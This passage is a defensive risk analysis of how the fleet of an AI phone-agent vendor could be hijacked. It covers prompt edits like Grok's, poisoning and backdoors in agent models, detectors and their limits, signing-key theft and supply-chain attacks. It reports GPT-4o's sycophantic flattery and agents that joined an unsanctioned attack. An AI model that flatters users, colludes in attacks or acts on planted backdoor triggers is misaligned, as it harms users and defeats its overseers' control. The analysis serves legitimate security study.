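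Kaseya said that it shut down its hosted version of VSA within an hour of the first warnings and told customers who ran their own servers to switch them off. It found no sign that the attackers had compromised the hosted version but kept it offline for more than a week, so customers whom the attackers had not touched also lost the service. A phone agent's vendor would similarly have to decide quickly, and with little information, whether to shut down its service.

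In August 2024, an attacker wiped pupils' devices in Singapore through Mobile Guardian, a tool that schools used to manage iPads and Chromebooks. Singapore's education ministry counted about 13,000 affected pupils at 26 secondary schools. Mobile Guardian said the unauthorised access to its platform had also affected devices in Europe and North America, but did not explain publicly how the attacker got in. A student had warned the ministry in May of a flaw that gave ordinary users an administrator's powers. The ministry said the company had already fixed that flaw, so it may be unrelated to the attack.

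Mobile Guardian suspended its service after discovering the intrusion on 4 August. The next day, the ministry announced that it would remove the software from all pupils' iPads and Chromebooks. This suggests that the attack was contained within about a day, although neither organisation said when the last device was wiped. The case is closer to a fleet compromise than Stryker's is, because the attacker went through the vendor's platform and reached several customers in different countries.

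An attacker can also use a management tool to steal instead of destroy. In 2020, the security company Check Point described an attack on an unnamed multinational whose management server had installed Cerberus, a banking trojan, on more than 75% of the company's Android devices. Check Point concluded that someone had broken into the server but did not establish how. Cerberus can record keystrokes, read text messages and steal login codes from Google's Authenticator app.

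The server could install Cerberus but could not give it every permission it needed, so Cerberus kept showing a fake update message until the user turned on its accessibility service. That let it tap through other screens by itself. A genuine phone agent that relies on the accessibility service already has this permission, so an intruder in its backend would not have to trick the user into granting it.

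Check Point noticed the malicious apps on 18 February 2020 but did not say when the attack was contained. The affected company couldn't be sure what Cerberus had done to its devices, so it decided to remove the malware by resetting them all to factory settings. Handala later also reset Stryker's phones, but as an attack.

### How a phone agent's backend differs

Intune keeps each customer's devices separate from every other customer's. The intruders at Stryker had the most powerful account a customer can hold, but it gave them no control over other companies' devices. To reach those, they would have had to take over other customers' accounts one by one or break into Microsoft's own systems.

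Phone-agent users rely on the vendor to act as administrator for all of them, so one employee of the vendor may have power over the whole fleet, which no single Intune customer has. A vendor could divide its users into groups with separate servers and administrators, but neither ByteDance nor Google has published enough to show whether it does.

The intruder's incentives would also differ. Handala wanted publicity, and its victims noticed the attack at once because their screens went blank. A thief who controlled a phone agent would do better to keep the phones working and make each theft look like an ordinary purchase. The table compares the two kinds of system on the points that matter most for such an attack.

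| | Remote-management tool | Phone agent's backend |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue commands | The customer's administrators and the programs they authorise. An intruder may also get in through a flaw in the vendor's product, as at Kaseya. | The vendor's model servers, and any staff whose console allows it. Users start tasks, but it is unclear whether the cloud can also start them. |
| Which commands exist | A set list, such as locate, lock, install and wipe. Scripts make the list almost unlimited on Windows computers. | A few simple actions, such as opening an app, tapping and typing. Together they cover most of what the user can do in the permitted apps. |
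| What the user sees | A wipe is obvious. A new app or changed setting may go unnoticed. | Perhaps only a notification, if the agent works on a hidden display. The user may first notice an unexpected order or payment. |
| Whether the effect can be undone | The owner can set up a wiped device again, but loses any data without a backup. | The user may be able to cancel an order or recover a payment. Nobody can make a thief forget a private message. |
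| Who is exposed | Usually one customer, as at Stryker. A break-in at the vendor can expose many, as at Mobile Guardian. | Possibly every user, if the same backend serves the whole fleet. |

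## Changes to the model, its instructions and its settings

An intruder who changes the model, its instructions or its settings can do it once and leave, while one who sends live commands has to stay in the vendor's systems for as long as the attack lasts. After the change, the vendor's own servers generate harmful taps whenever users start tasks, until staff find the change and reverse it.

Vendors routinely change the model, its instructions and its settings. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Users received them without having to install anything.

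### How a change reaches every phone

If the model runs in the cloud, the vendor can replace it without changing anything on the phones. The phones keep uploading screenshots and receiving taps, but a different model chooses the taps.

The vendor can also keep the model and edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that the servers put in front of every user's request. These might tell a phone agent to pick the cheapest suitable car and to stop before payment. Training a replacement model takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but anyone who can edit the instructions could add "always buy from this shop".

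Settings files hold values that the software looks up as it runs, such as which apps the agent may operate or whether it must ask before paying. Google's list of apps for Gemini is one example. If the vendor's servers decide when to ask the user, changing one setting from "yes" to "no" could remove that safeguard from the whole fleet.

A change of this kind affects a phone only when the agent next runs on it. Suppose again that 200,000 owners each start five tasks a day. That makes a million tasks a day, or about 42,000 an hour. A harmful edit left in place for three hours would affect about 125,000 tasks, and the intruder would not have to watch any of them.

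### The checks that a server change escapes

Android installs an app update only if it has a valid signature from the same maker as the version already on the phone. If the update comes through an app store, the store can scan it and reject it. The vendor can also release the update in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few phones first.

An app update also leaves evidence. Each phone holds a copy of the new version, with its own version number, and outside researchers can take it apart and compare it with the old one. Android Authority learned much of what it reported about Gemini's automation by reading code this way.

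A change on the server goes through none of these checks unless the vendor builds its own. The phone receives no new file with a signature to verify, no app store reviews the change, and the app's version number stays the same. Outsiders can detect the change only from the agent's behavior, which is hard because a model's choices vary anyway. The vendor can require a review, run tests and release the change in stages, but these steps all happen inside its own systems, where an intruder or a hurried employee may be able to skip them.

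Settings that the vendor sends to the phone are easier to inspect. Siddiqui could count the apps on Google's list because phones receive a copy, but nobody outside the company can inspect instructions that stay on its servers. A model that ran on the phone would also be easier to check, because the vendor would have to deliver it as a file and the phone could reject any file without a valid signature.

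### The edit to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours and that one of the questions came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to someone who asked about a player's salary.

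xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and then posted an explanation. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's internal policies. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the edit to an employee and adds that it had skipped xAI's normal code review. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

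This is the company's own version of an embarrassing episode, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, one person changed how Grok answered users across X without anyone else's approval. An intruder with access to that person's account could presumably have done the same.

People noticed the clumsy edit to Grok's instructions at once because Grok raised the topic in unrelated public conversations. A phone agent's users see only their own screens, so an edit that changed one purchase in a hundred might look to each victim like an ordinary mistake. The vendor would have to connect the complaints before it recognised an attack.

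xAI announced three remedies, which Gonzales lists in an article for the technology site eWeek. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review changes more strictly and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Stricter review would help only if xAI also made it technically impossible to skip, since the company already had a review process in May. Publication lets outsiders read the official instructions, but they can't tell from GitHub whether the servers are using them. An intruder would edit the text on the servers and leave the public copy alone.

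The May edit followed an incident in February that xAI had also blamed on an unauthorised change, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". A reviewer who finds an edit reasonable may therefore still misjudge its effect on the model, so the vendor has to test the model with the new instructions before releasing them.

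### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to influence a model without access to the vendor's systems. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post documents designed to give the model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. The vendor would then release the model with the backdoor in it.

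In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many documents this takes. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

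Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random word fragments, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, the researchers gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured how unpredictable their continuations were. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size.

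Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. But 250 were enough, and they made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Developers therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean text to make poisoned documents harmless.

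However, the study does not show that an attacker can plant harmful phone actions. Gibberish is harmless, and it is easy to learn because almost any random output counts as success. To steal money through a shopping app, a model would have to recognise the page, find the right button and do the same on several more screens. The tested models had also completed only the first stage of training. A phone agent is trained further to follow instructions and operate apps, which might weaken a backdoor. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and they leave harmful actions by agents to future work.

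Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested such actions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, though with agents that type commands on a computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then turned them into agents using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run one fixed, harmful command.

With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of the test prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to plant, it did so on about 10%. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

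That share of the text amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. This came from a single training run, so the exact figure is unreliable. But 2,500 is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, so harmful actions seem to need many more poisoned documents than gibberish does. The attack was also stronger in larger models, so the low figure is not very reassuring. The agents only had to repeat a memorised command, and a series of taps that depends on what is on the screen may be harder to plant.

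### Backdoors in agents that operate screens

An attacker who can alter the model directly does not need to rely on web text. Such an attacker could be an intruder in the vendor's training systems, or someone who publishes a poisoned model that the vendor builds on. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an intermediate route, poisoning the recorded tasks that agents learn from, and reports that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough there too.

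In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used additional training to plant backdoors in open-source phone agents. When an ordinary-looking notification from a certain app appeared, the agent took an action the researchers had chosen, such as pressing a particular spot or declaring the task finished. In their main comparison of four agents, the attack worked in 90% to 96% of triggered tests on average. The researchers warn that a single poisoned model could affect everyone who uses software built on it.

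The tests used recorded screens instead of live phones. The agents were weak even without a backdoor, getting every step of a task right in at most 12% of cases. The planted click went to a preset position, whatever the screen displayed. That might be enough to end a task early or open the wrong page, but theft would normally require the right taps on several screens in a row.

A vendor's usual tests would probably miss a backdoor like this. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained five backdoored versions of a model that operates screens. On ordinary steps, these versions chose the correct action 85.6% to 86.8% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a clean version. When the trigger appeared, they were at least 98% likely to do what the attacker wanted.

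Kou and colleagues, who include researchers at the phone maker Huawei, also built a detector. It relies on the idea that changing the request should make an uncompromised agent tap somewhere else, while blurring an unrelated part of the screen should make little difference. When the model's internal state looks unusual, the detector makes both changes and checks the agent's response. It caught about 97% of triggered steps on average, raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean steps, and made each clean step take about a tenth longer. It caught 97.5% and 88% of triggered steps on two more backdoored models, which the researchers had set aside until the scoring method was final.

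At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a fleet running a million tasks a day, each a dozen steps long, would produce about 84,000 false alarms daily, far too many for a vendor's staff to examine. The detector also needs access to the model's parameters, so it would normally run on the vendor's own servers, where an intruder might switch it off. Because Kou and colleagues designed it for backdoors inside the model, a vendor could not count on it to catch an edit to the standing instructions.

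So far, the evidence for planted backdoors comes from laboratories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, in which a dormant backdoor had led to destruction by many agents together. Editing a line of instructions is also much easier than poisoning a model, and someone has already made such an edit at a major AI company, so for now a vendor has more reason to worry about edited instructions than about a backdoor.

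### Errors without an attacker

A faulty settings file caused one of the largest computer outages ever. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent new detection settings to Windows machines running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That is about 109,000 machines for each minute the file was live, some 250 times the rate at which the attackers at Stryker reportedly wiped devices.

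According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), Falcon expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. When Falcon looked up the extra field, it read past the end of the input list in memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of setting in March and released four sets by late April without trouble. But The Hacker News (2024) explains that the tests and earlier releases had used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon didn't need to read the field until the July update. CrowdStrike's program for checking settings before release also had a bug, which let the faulty settings through.

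CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the file as a "content configuration update" released as part of regular operations. Customers could stay a version or two behind on Falcon itself in case a new version had faults, but this did not help them here because the settings went to older versions too. The mistake lasted little more than an hour. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

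OpenAI took longer to recognise its mistake with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the earlier version back and paying users would follow. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million.

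OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings of answers, in an update to GPT-4o. The company tested the update before release, but none of its standard tests measured sycophancy.

A flattering answer is harder to notice than a crashed computer because it looks much like a normal answer. A phone agent's errors could also be easy or hard to notice. If an update made the agent unable to open apps, users would complain within minutes. If it made the agent slightly too willing to accept a more expensive ride, the vendor might take three days to react, as OpenAI did. At a million tasks a day, the agent would carry out three million tasks before then. Restoring the old model would stop the errors but would not refund users who had already overpaid.

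### Why copies of one model fail alike

The same model, with the same parameters and standing instructions, operates every phone in a fleet, so two phones that upload similar screens with similar requests will usually receive the same tap command. Vendors often add some randomness to the model's choices, which can change the result when two actions are about equally likely but rarely does when one is much more likely.

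Suppose a taxi company redesigns its booking page, and the model confuses the button that adds a tip with the one that confirms the destination. If a thousand people used the new page, most would make no mistakes, and the rest would make various ones. The agent, however, might press the wrong button on every phone that orders a taxi that day, even though its vendor had changed nothing.

Shared faults matter even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 1% of its million daily tasks wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 tasks go wrong each day, and the total will rarely be more than 300 above or below that, so the vendor can set money aside for refunds. Now suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a shared fault that ruins every task. The long-run average is still 10,000 errors a day, but all million tasks fail on about one day in 100 and none fail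 on the other days.

Real faults would usually fall between these extremes, because phones differ in their apps, languages and permissions. Matsuoka points out that the same behaviour can do very different amounts of damage depending on what each agent is allowed to do. For example, a model's bias towards one shop can't hurt someone who lets it order only taxis.

Agents can also go wrong together when they communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, examines an incident in which many OpenAI agents joined one unsanctioned attack through a shared message board.

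Buying different brands of phone may not spread the risk. ByteDance already supplies AI models to several phone makers, and even separate vendors may build on the same underlying model. For example, all the phone agents that Luo and colleagues tested came from one open model, Qwen-VL-Chat. If that model had contained a backdoor, all the agents might have inherited it.

Shared faults also weaken the safeguard of having a second model approve each tap before the phone performs it. If the second model is a copy of the first, it will probably misread the same buttons, and a trigger on the screen could activate the same backdoor in both.

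## Signing keys and software updates

An intruder who can issue a software update can remove any safety checks from the agent's software on the phone, while one who sends live commands or edits the model's instructions has to get past them. But updates are harder to fake, because the intruder needs the vendor's signing key or a way to make the vendor sign harmful software.

### The keys a phone checks

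Signing works with a pair of keys. The vendor keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a file's contents. The phone checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a file called a certificate. The public key can't produce new signatures, and the check fails if anyone has altered the signed file. Android phones use different keys for apps, for the core of the system and for updates to the whole system.

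The app signing key belongs to the app's maker. Developers can generate their own certificates without anyone's permission, according to the Android Open Source Project's guide to app signing, and Android does not verify them with a central authority. A signature therefore proves only that a new version of an app was signed with the same key as the old one, not who made the app.

An update must have a matching signature, the same application ID as the installed app, and a version number at least as high, according to Android Developers' *How app updates work*. Sometimes the user must also approve it. The new version keeps the old one's data and, normally, the permissions the user has granted. A fake update to an agent that relies on the accessibility service could therefore read screens and tap in other apps without asking the user for further access.

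The phone's maker holds the platform key and uses it to sign the core of its version of Android. An app signed with that key qualifies for permissions such as INJECT_EVENTS and can also ask to run under the system's identity, with the system's powers.

Phone makers used to have little control over which apps could do this. Since Android 15, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist*, a maker can list the apps it allows, and an ordinary phone won't install any other app that makes the request. The rule covers apps that didn't come with the phone, so it may not stop a fake update to a preloaded one.

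Whoever holds the system update key can replace the operating system, including the checks that Android itself makes. The Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for release* describes how the phone usually checks such an update twice. The running system compares the signature with its list of accepted keys. Recovery, a small separate system that installs the update, then compares it with a second list.

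Many phones also have a feature called Verified Boot, which uses another key to check the operating system each time the phone starts. If the maker stores that key separately, a thief with only the system update key could get an altered system past the earlier checks, but the phone would refuse to start it.

The damage a thief could do with signing keys stolen from a vendor depends on which keys the vendor holds. Google presumably holds all of them for the Pixel. On a Galaxy, a thief with Google's app keys could replace the assistant but not the operating system. A thief with ByteDance's keys presumably couldn't replace the operating system on the Doubao phone either, because ZTE makes the phone.

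### What a thief can do with a stolen key

A thief with a stolen key can make software that phones will accept, but still has to get it onto them. The vendor's update service reaches the whole fleet, but the thief may not have access to it. The thief could instead send users a link to a fake version or publish it in a less careful app store. Android Developers' guide points out that nothing built into Android stops one store from updating an app that came from another, provided the signatures match. But either route would probably reach only a small part of the fleet.

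An intruder who controls the update service without having the signing key can send a file to every phone, but the phones will all reject it.

Google Play protects many apps by separating the developer's key from the one that phones check. Google's *Use Play App Signing* describes how Google keeps the app signing key on its own servers, while the developer uses a separate upload key to prove to Google that a new version is genuine. A thief can't use the upload key to sign an app that phones will accept, and Google can reset it. But a thief who also gets into the developer's Play account can submit their own version, which Google will sign if it passes review. The service doesn't protect phones sold in mainland China, where Google Play isn't available.

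From Android 17, an app can carry two signatures, one of which resists attacks by future quantum computers. An update to such an app fails if it has only one of them, according to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2*. A thief would therefore need both keys to sign an update. But Google holds both keys for apps that use its signing service, so one break-in at Google might expose both. Threshold signing would avoid this by giving the keys to separate people.

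A thief could also use a stolen key to shut the vendor out. Android lets developers change keys by using the old key to sign a certificate for the new one, according to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*. A thief with the old key could therefore certify a key of their own and sign an update with it. A phone that installed this update would normally reject the vendor's next genuine one, because the vendor would still be signing with the old key.

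Windows accepts certificates from many companies, so attackers there often don't need to steal a key. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an industry body that sets rules for certificates, notes that the attackers behind most large malware campaigns prefer to set up shell companies and obtain certificates in those companies' names. On Android, an update to an installed app has to match the old version's key, so a shell company's certificate won't work and the attacker has to steal the vendor's key. The forum associates such thefts with well-resourced attackers who can break into corporate networks.

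### The platform keys that signed malware

By 2022, someone had obtained the platform keys of several phone and chip makers. On 30 November that year, Google published a report by one of its engineers, Łukasz Siewierski, that listed ten platform certificates and malware signed with them. 9to5Google looked up the malware samples in VirusTotal, a public database, and found that the keys belonged to companies including Samsung, LG and the chip maker MediaTek.

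An app signed with one of these keys could run with the system's privileges on that maker's phones, without asking the user. But the samples were only adware, which makes money by showing ads. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) suggests from this that the keys may have circulated widely, since state-sponsored spies would probably have used them more discreetly. How they leaked is still unclear. VirusTotal scanned some of the samples as early as 2016, so criminals may have had at least one key for six years.

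The thieves still lacked a good way to deliver their malware. Rapid7 points out that phone makers use different keys for system updates, so the thieves could not send out a fake version of Android. Google said there was no sign that the malware had ever been on Google Play. The remaining targets were users who installed apps from elsewhere. According to 9to5Google, a thief could have disguised malware as an update to Samsung's Bixby assistant, because Samsung had signed Bixby with the stolen key on at least some phones.

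Rapid7 says Google received the report on 11 November 2022, while 9to5Google says it was in May. Google said the makers had acted promptly, but 9to5Google found that Samsung had apparently still been signing new versions of its apps with a leaked key within the previous few days. Replacing a key on phones already in use takes time.

Google advised phone makers to sign as few apps as possible with the platform key. An agent with INJECT_EVENTS conflicts with this advice because the phone's maker has to sign with the platform key again whenever the component that taps the screen changes.

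### OpenAI's signing certificates

OpenAI may have come close to losing a signing key on 31 March 2026. Attackers had published a malicious version of Axios, a free library that programs use to send web requests. An automated workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran it. The workflow had access to the certificate and other material that mark ChatGPT's desktop app and three other Mac programs as genuine.

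OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) that the attackers had probably not copied the certificate. It based this partly on when the malicious code ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificate, altered its software or reached user data. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

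If the attackers had copied the certificate, they would still have needed a way to deliver a fake app. OpenAI warned users about the obvious routes, which were download links in emails, messages and advertisements. Apple's notarization, a check that Mac apps normally go through before release, was another obstacle. OpenAI blocked new notarizations under the old certificate, so by default a Mac would refuse to open a newly made fake unless the user overrode the warning.

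OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the workflow's settings. The workflow referred to outside code by a floating tag, a label that someone can later move to different code. It should have used a hash, which is computed from the code's exact contents and matches nothing else. The workflow also had no minimum age for new packages. Ignoring packages less than a few days old would have given other people time to discover the poisoned one first.

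The poisoned Axios package seems to have run on relatively few computers. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, and that another, Wiz, saw the malicious version run in 3% of affected environments. However, it did run in OpenAI's signing workflow. The attack was part of a broader campaign, so the attackers may not have chosen OpenAI as a target.

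OpenAI had a second exposure within weeks. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which OpenAI published on 13 May, reports that malware from another poisoned library had reached two employees' computers. The attackers used those computers to get into some of the company's code repositories and steal a limited number of credentials. Those repositories also held signing certificates, and OpenAI described its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted". It found no malware signed with them and again replaced its certificates.

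After the Axios incident, OpenAI began to introduce protections, including a minimum age for packages. The attackers got into the two employees' computers before the protections had reached those machines.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, although it hired outside investigators. They show that signing keys were exposed to an attacker twice in two months, at a company with far more money for security than most.

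A vendor can keep its signing key in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key. Malware in the signing workflow then can't copy the key, but it may still be able to give the device a harmful file to sign.

### Harmful updates that the vendor signed

Software companies use a build system to turn source code into the finished program that customers install. An intruder who can alter the program there does not need to steal a signing key or find a way to deliver the harmful version, because the company will sign it and send it to customers as a normal update.

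Attackers put a small program on the system that SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, used to build its Orion product. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the program checked every second whether the system was compiling Orion. When it was, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor. It restored the original when the job was finished, so a programmer who read the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

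SolarWinds began distributing the affected versions in March 2020 and told investors in December that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks on each system before contacting the attackers. The attackers chose which victims to pursue, and SolarWinds later estimated that they had used the backdoor to break into fewer than 100. They had removed their program from the build system in June, six months before anyone discovered the attack. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

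The attackers who compromised CCleaner, a Windows cleanup program from the British company Piriform, were even more selective. They got into Piriform's network in March 2017 through remote-access software on a developer's computer. In August, Piriform released a signed version of CCleaner with a backdoor in it.

Avast, which had bought Piriform in July, estimated that 2.27 million users had installed an affected version. About 1.65 million computers contacted the attackers' server and sent it details about themselves. According to the server's surviving records, only 40 computers received the second program, which the attackers reserved mainly for technology and telecoms companies.

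One of those companies was the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS. In 2018, attackers used ASUS's update tool, Live Update, to distribute a backdoor in an operation that the security company Kaspersky named ShadowHammer. Kaspersky's researchers have suggested that the attackers may have got into ASUS through the CCleaner attack.

The ASUS attackers altered an old version of the update tool, from 2015, and signed it with genuine ASUS certificates. That suggests they could get files signed but couldn't change the current source code. Kaspersky found the backdoor on the computers of 57,000 of its users and estimated that it had reached more than a million people in all.

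The program compared each computer's network hardware address with a built-in list of about 600 addresses. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program from the attackers' server. Otherwise, it did nothing further. Kaspersky could not obtain the second program because the attackers had already shut down the server, so the number of listed computers that received it is unknown.

The attackers behind NotPetya did not select their victims in this way. They released it through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The security company ESET found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates, the earliest from 14 April 2017. The attackers used this backdoor to release NotPetya on 27 June. It scrambled the contents of hard disks, and the attackers demanded a ransom even though they had no means of restoring the data.

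NotPetya then spread through each company's network by itself, using stolen passwords and known flaws in Windows. It hit many companies outside Ukraine through their Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. A former White House adviser later confirmed an estimate that the total damage exceeded $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military.

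### The Keenadu backdoor

Of these cases, Keenadu involves the devices most similar to phones. It is a backdoor in the firmware (built-in system software) of Android tablets from several makers. Kaspersky described it in February 2026 in *Divide and conquer* on its research site, Securelist, and named Alldocube as one of the makers.

Kaspersky's researchers analyzed firmware that they downloaded from Alldocube's website. In one model, they found Keenadu in firmware dated 18 August 2023 and in every later version they examined, including some that Alldocube released after publicly admitting that one of its models contained malware. Another model's first firmware was clean, but all later updates contained Keenadu, so an owner who updated that tablet would have installed the backdoor.

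All the infected firmware had valid signatures. An intruder with access only to the update server could not have produced them, so Kaspersky concluded that someone had very probably added Keenadu before signing, while the firmware was being built. The researchers also learned that the malicious file had been in a source code folder for components from the chip maker MediaTek. Its name made it look like a MediaTek component, but no such component exists. The makers may therefore have signed the firmware without knowing it contained Keenadu. Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* gives the same explanation but takes it from Kaspersky, so it isn't independent confirmation.

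Keenadu loads a copy of itself into every app that starts on the tablet, which defeats Android's separation between apps. It can also give any app any permission, so its operators could do anything a phone agent can do, and more. So far they seem to have used it mainly for advertising fraud, by clicking on advertisements and claiming payment for app installations. Some users reported that their tablets had added items to shopping carts without their knowledge, much as a misused phone agent might.

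Keenadu's server sends no further programs until two and a half months after the backdoor first runs, so a vendor that released an infected update in stages over a week or two would have seen nothing unusual. Keenadu also checks a signature on each program it downloads, as a legitimate vendor's software would, so only its operators can give it new ones.

Kaspersky found that 13,715 users had "encountered Keenadu or its modules", though headlines often report this as more than 13,000 infected devices. These people presumably used Kaspersky's security software, and some met a module in an ordinary app on a device with clean firmware, so the number of tablets with infected firmware could be lower. It could also be much higher, because many owners of cheap tablets won't have Kaspersky's software.

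The table compares the five cases. Time to discovery runs from the first known release of the harmful version to the date researchers or the company identified it. For Keenadu, it runs instead to Kaspersky's first public disclosure, which The Hacker News dates to late December 2025.

| Case | Point of entry | Received the code | Actually exploited | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (2017) | M.E.Doc's source code and update server | Unknown. Reports at the time put M.E.Doc on about a million computers in Ukraine. | Every computer it could reach, including many that never had M.E.Doc. The total is unknown. | Hours for NotPetya itself, more than ten weeks for the backdoor |
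| CCleaner (2017) | Piriform's build system | About 2.27 million users | 40 computers in the surviving records | Four weeks |
| ASUS ShadowHammer (2018, disclosed 2019) | ASUS's signing and update systems | More than a million users, by Kaspersky's estimate | Unknown. The attackers listed about 600 addresses. | About seven months |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Orion's build system | Fewer than 18,000 customers, each with one or more systems | Fewer than 100 customers | Between eight and nine months |
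| Keenadu (2023 onwards) | The firmware's source code, before signing | Unknown. 13,715 users encountered Keenadu or its modules. | Unknown, mainly for advertising fraud | About 28 months |

The table contains only attacks that somebody discovered. Attacks on very few computers are the least likely to be discovered, so selective attacks may be more common than these five cases suggest.

### Selective and indiscriminate attacks

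The spies exploited only about one in 41,000 of the computers that contacted the CCleaner attackers' server, and at most about one in 180 of SolarWinds' affected customers. They presumably cared about only a few organisations, and breaking into each one took skilled people's time. They also had a strong reason to leave the rest alone, because every intrusion raised the risk of detection.

The attackers' risk of discovery grows quickly with the number of devices they exploit. Suppose each exploited device has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading someone to discover the operation. The chance that nobody discovers it with *n* devices is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 99.6% with 40 devices, about 17% with 18,000, and practically zero with 200,000.

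SolarWinds fits this reasoning. The security company FireEye, one of the few victims the attackers had chosen, exposed the whole operation when it investigated its own breach and found the backdoor. The CCleaner and ASUS cases fit less well, because researchers found the backdoors in CCleaner and ASUS's update tool by examining the software itself, which they could have done even if the attackers had exploited nobody.

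A spy who gained control of a phone agent's updates would probably also target only a few phones. The spy could send the harmful update to every phone and have it stay inactive unless it found a particular phone number or account, but researchers could then take apart the copy on any of those phones. If the spy could send live commands to the chosen phones instead, there would be no such copy to find. An update would be more attractive to a spy who wanted to keep access after the vendor had secured its cloud service.

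Saboteurs have less reason to hold back, because they want people to notice the damage and discovery matters to them only if it comes before they have finished. The nearest equivalent to NotPetya would be a false system update that left phones unable to start. Issuing one would require the phone maker's keys or build system, so an agent's vendor that holds only an app key could not do it.

Thieves most resemble Keenadu's operators, who make a little money from each of many devices. This pattern probably suits an agent fleet best. Criminals who steal from accounts by hand can handle only so many victims a day. On an agent fleet, the vendor's own model could read each screen and find the right buttons, so thieves could rob more phones without adding people.

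The risk of discovery would still limit attackers. Advertising fraud costs a tablet's owner almost nothing directly, which helps explain how Keenadu lasted for more than two years, but unauthorised purchases appear on bank statements. Thieves might go unnoticed for months if they took very small amounts. If they took large amounts, they would have to take as much as they could before the vendor reacted.

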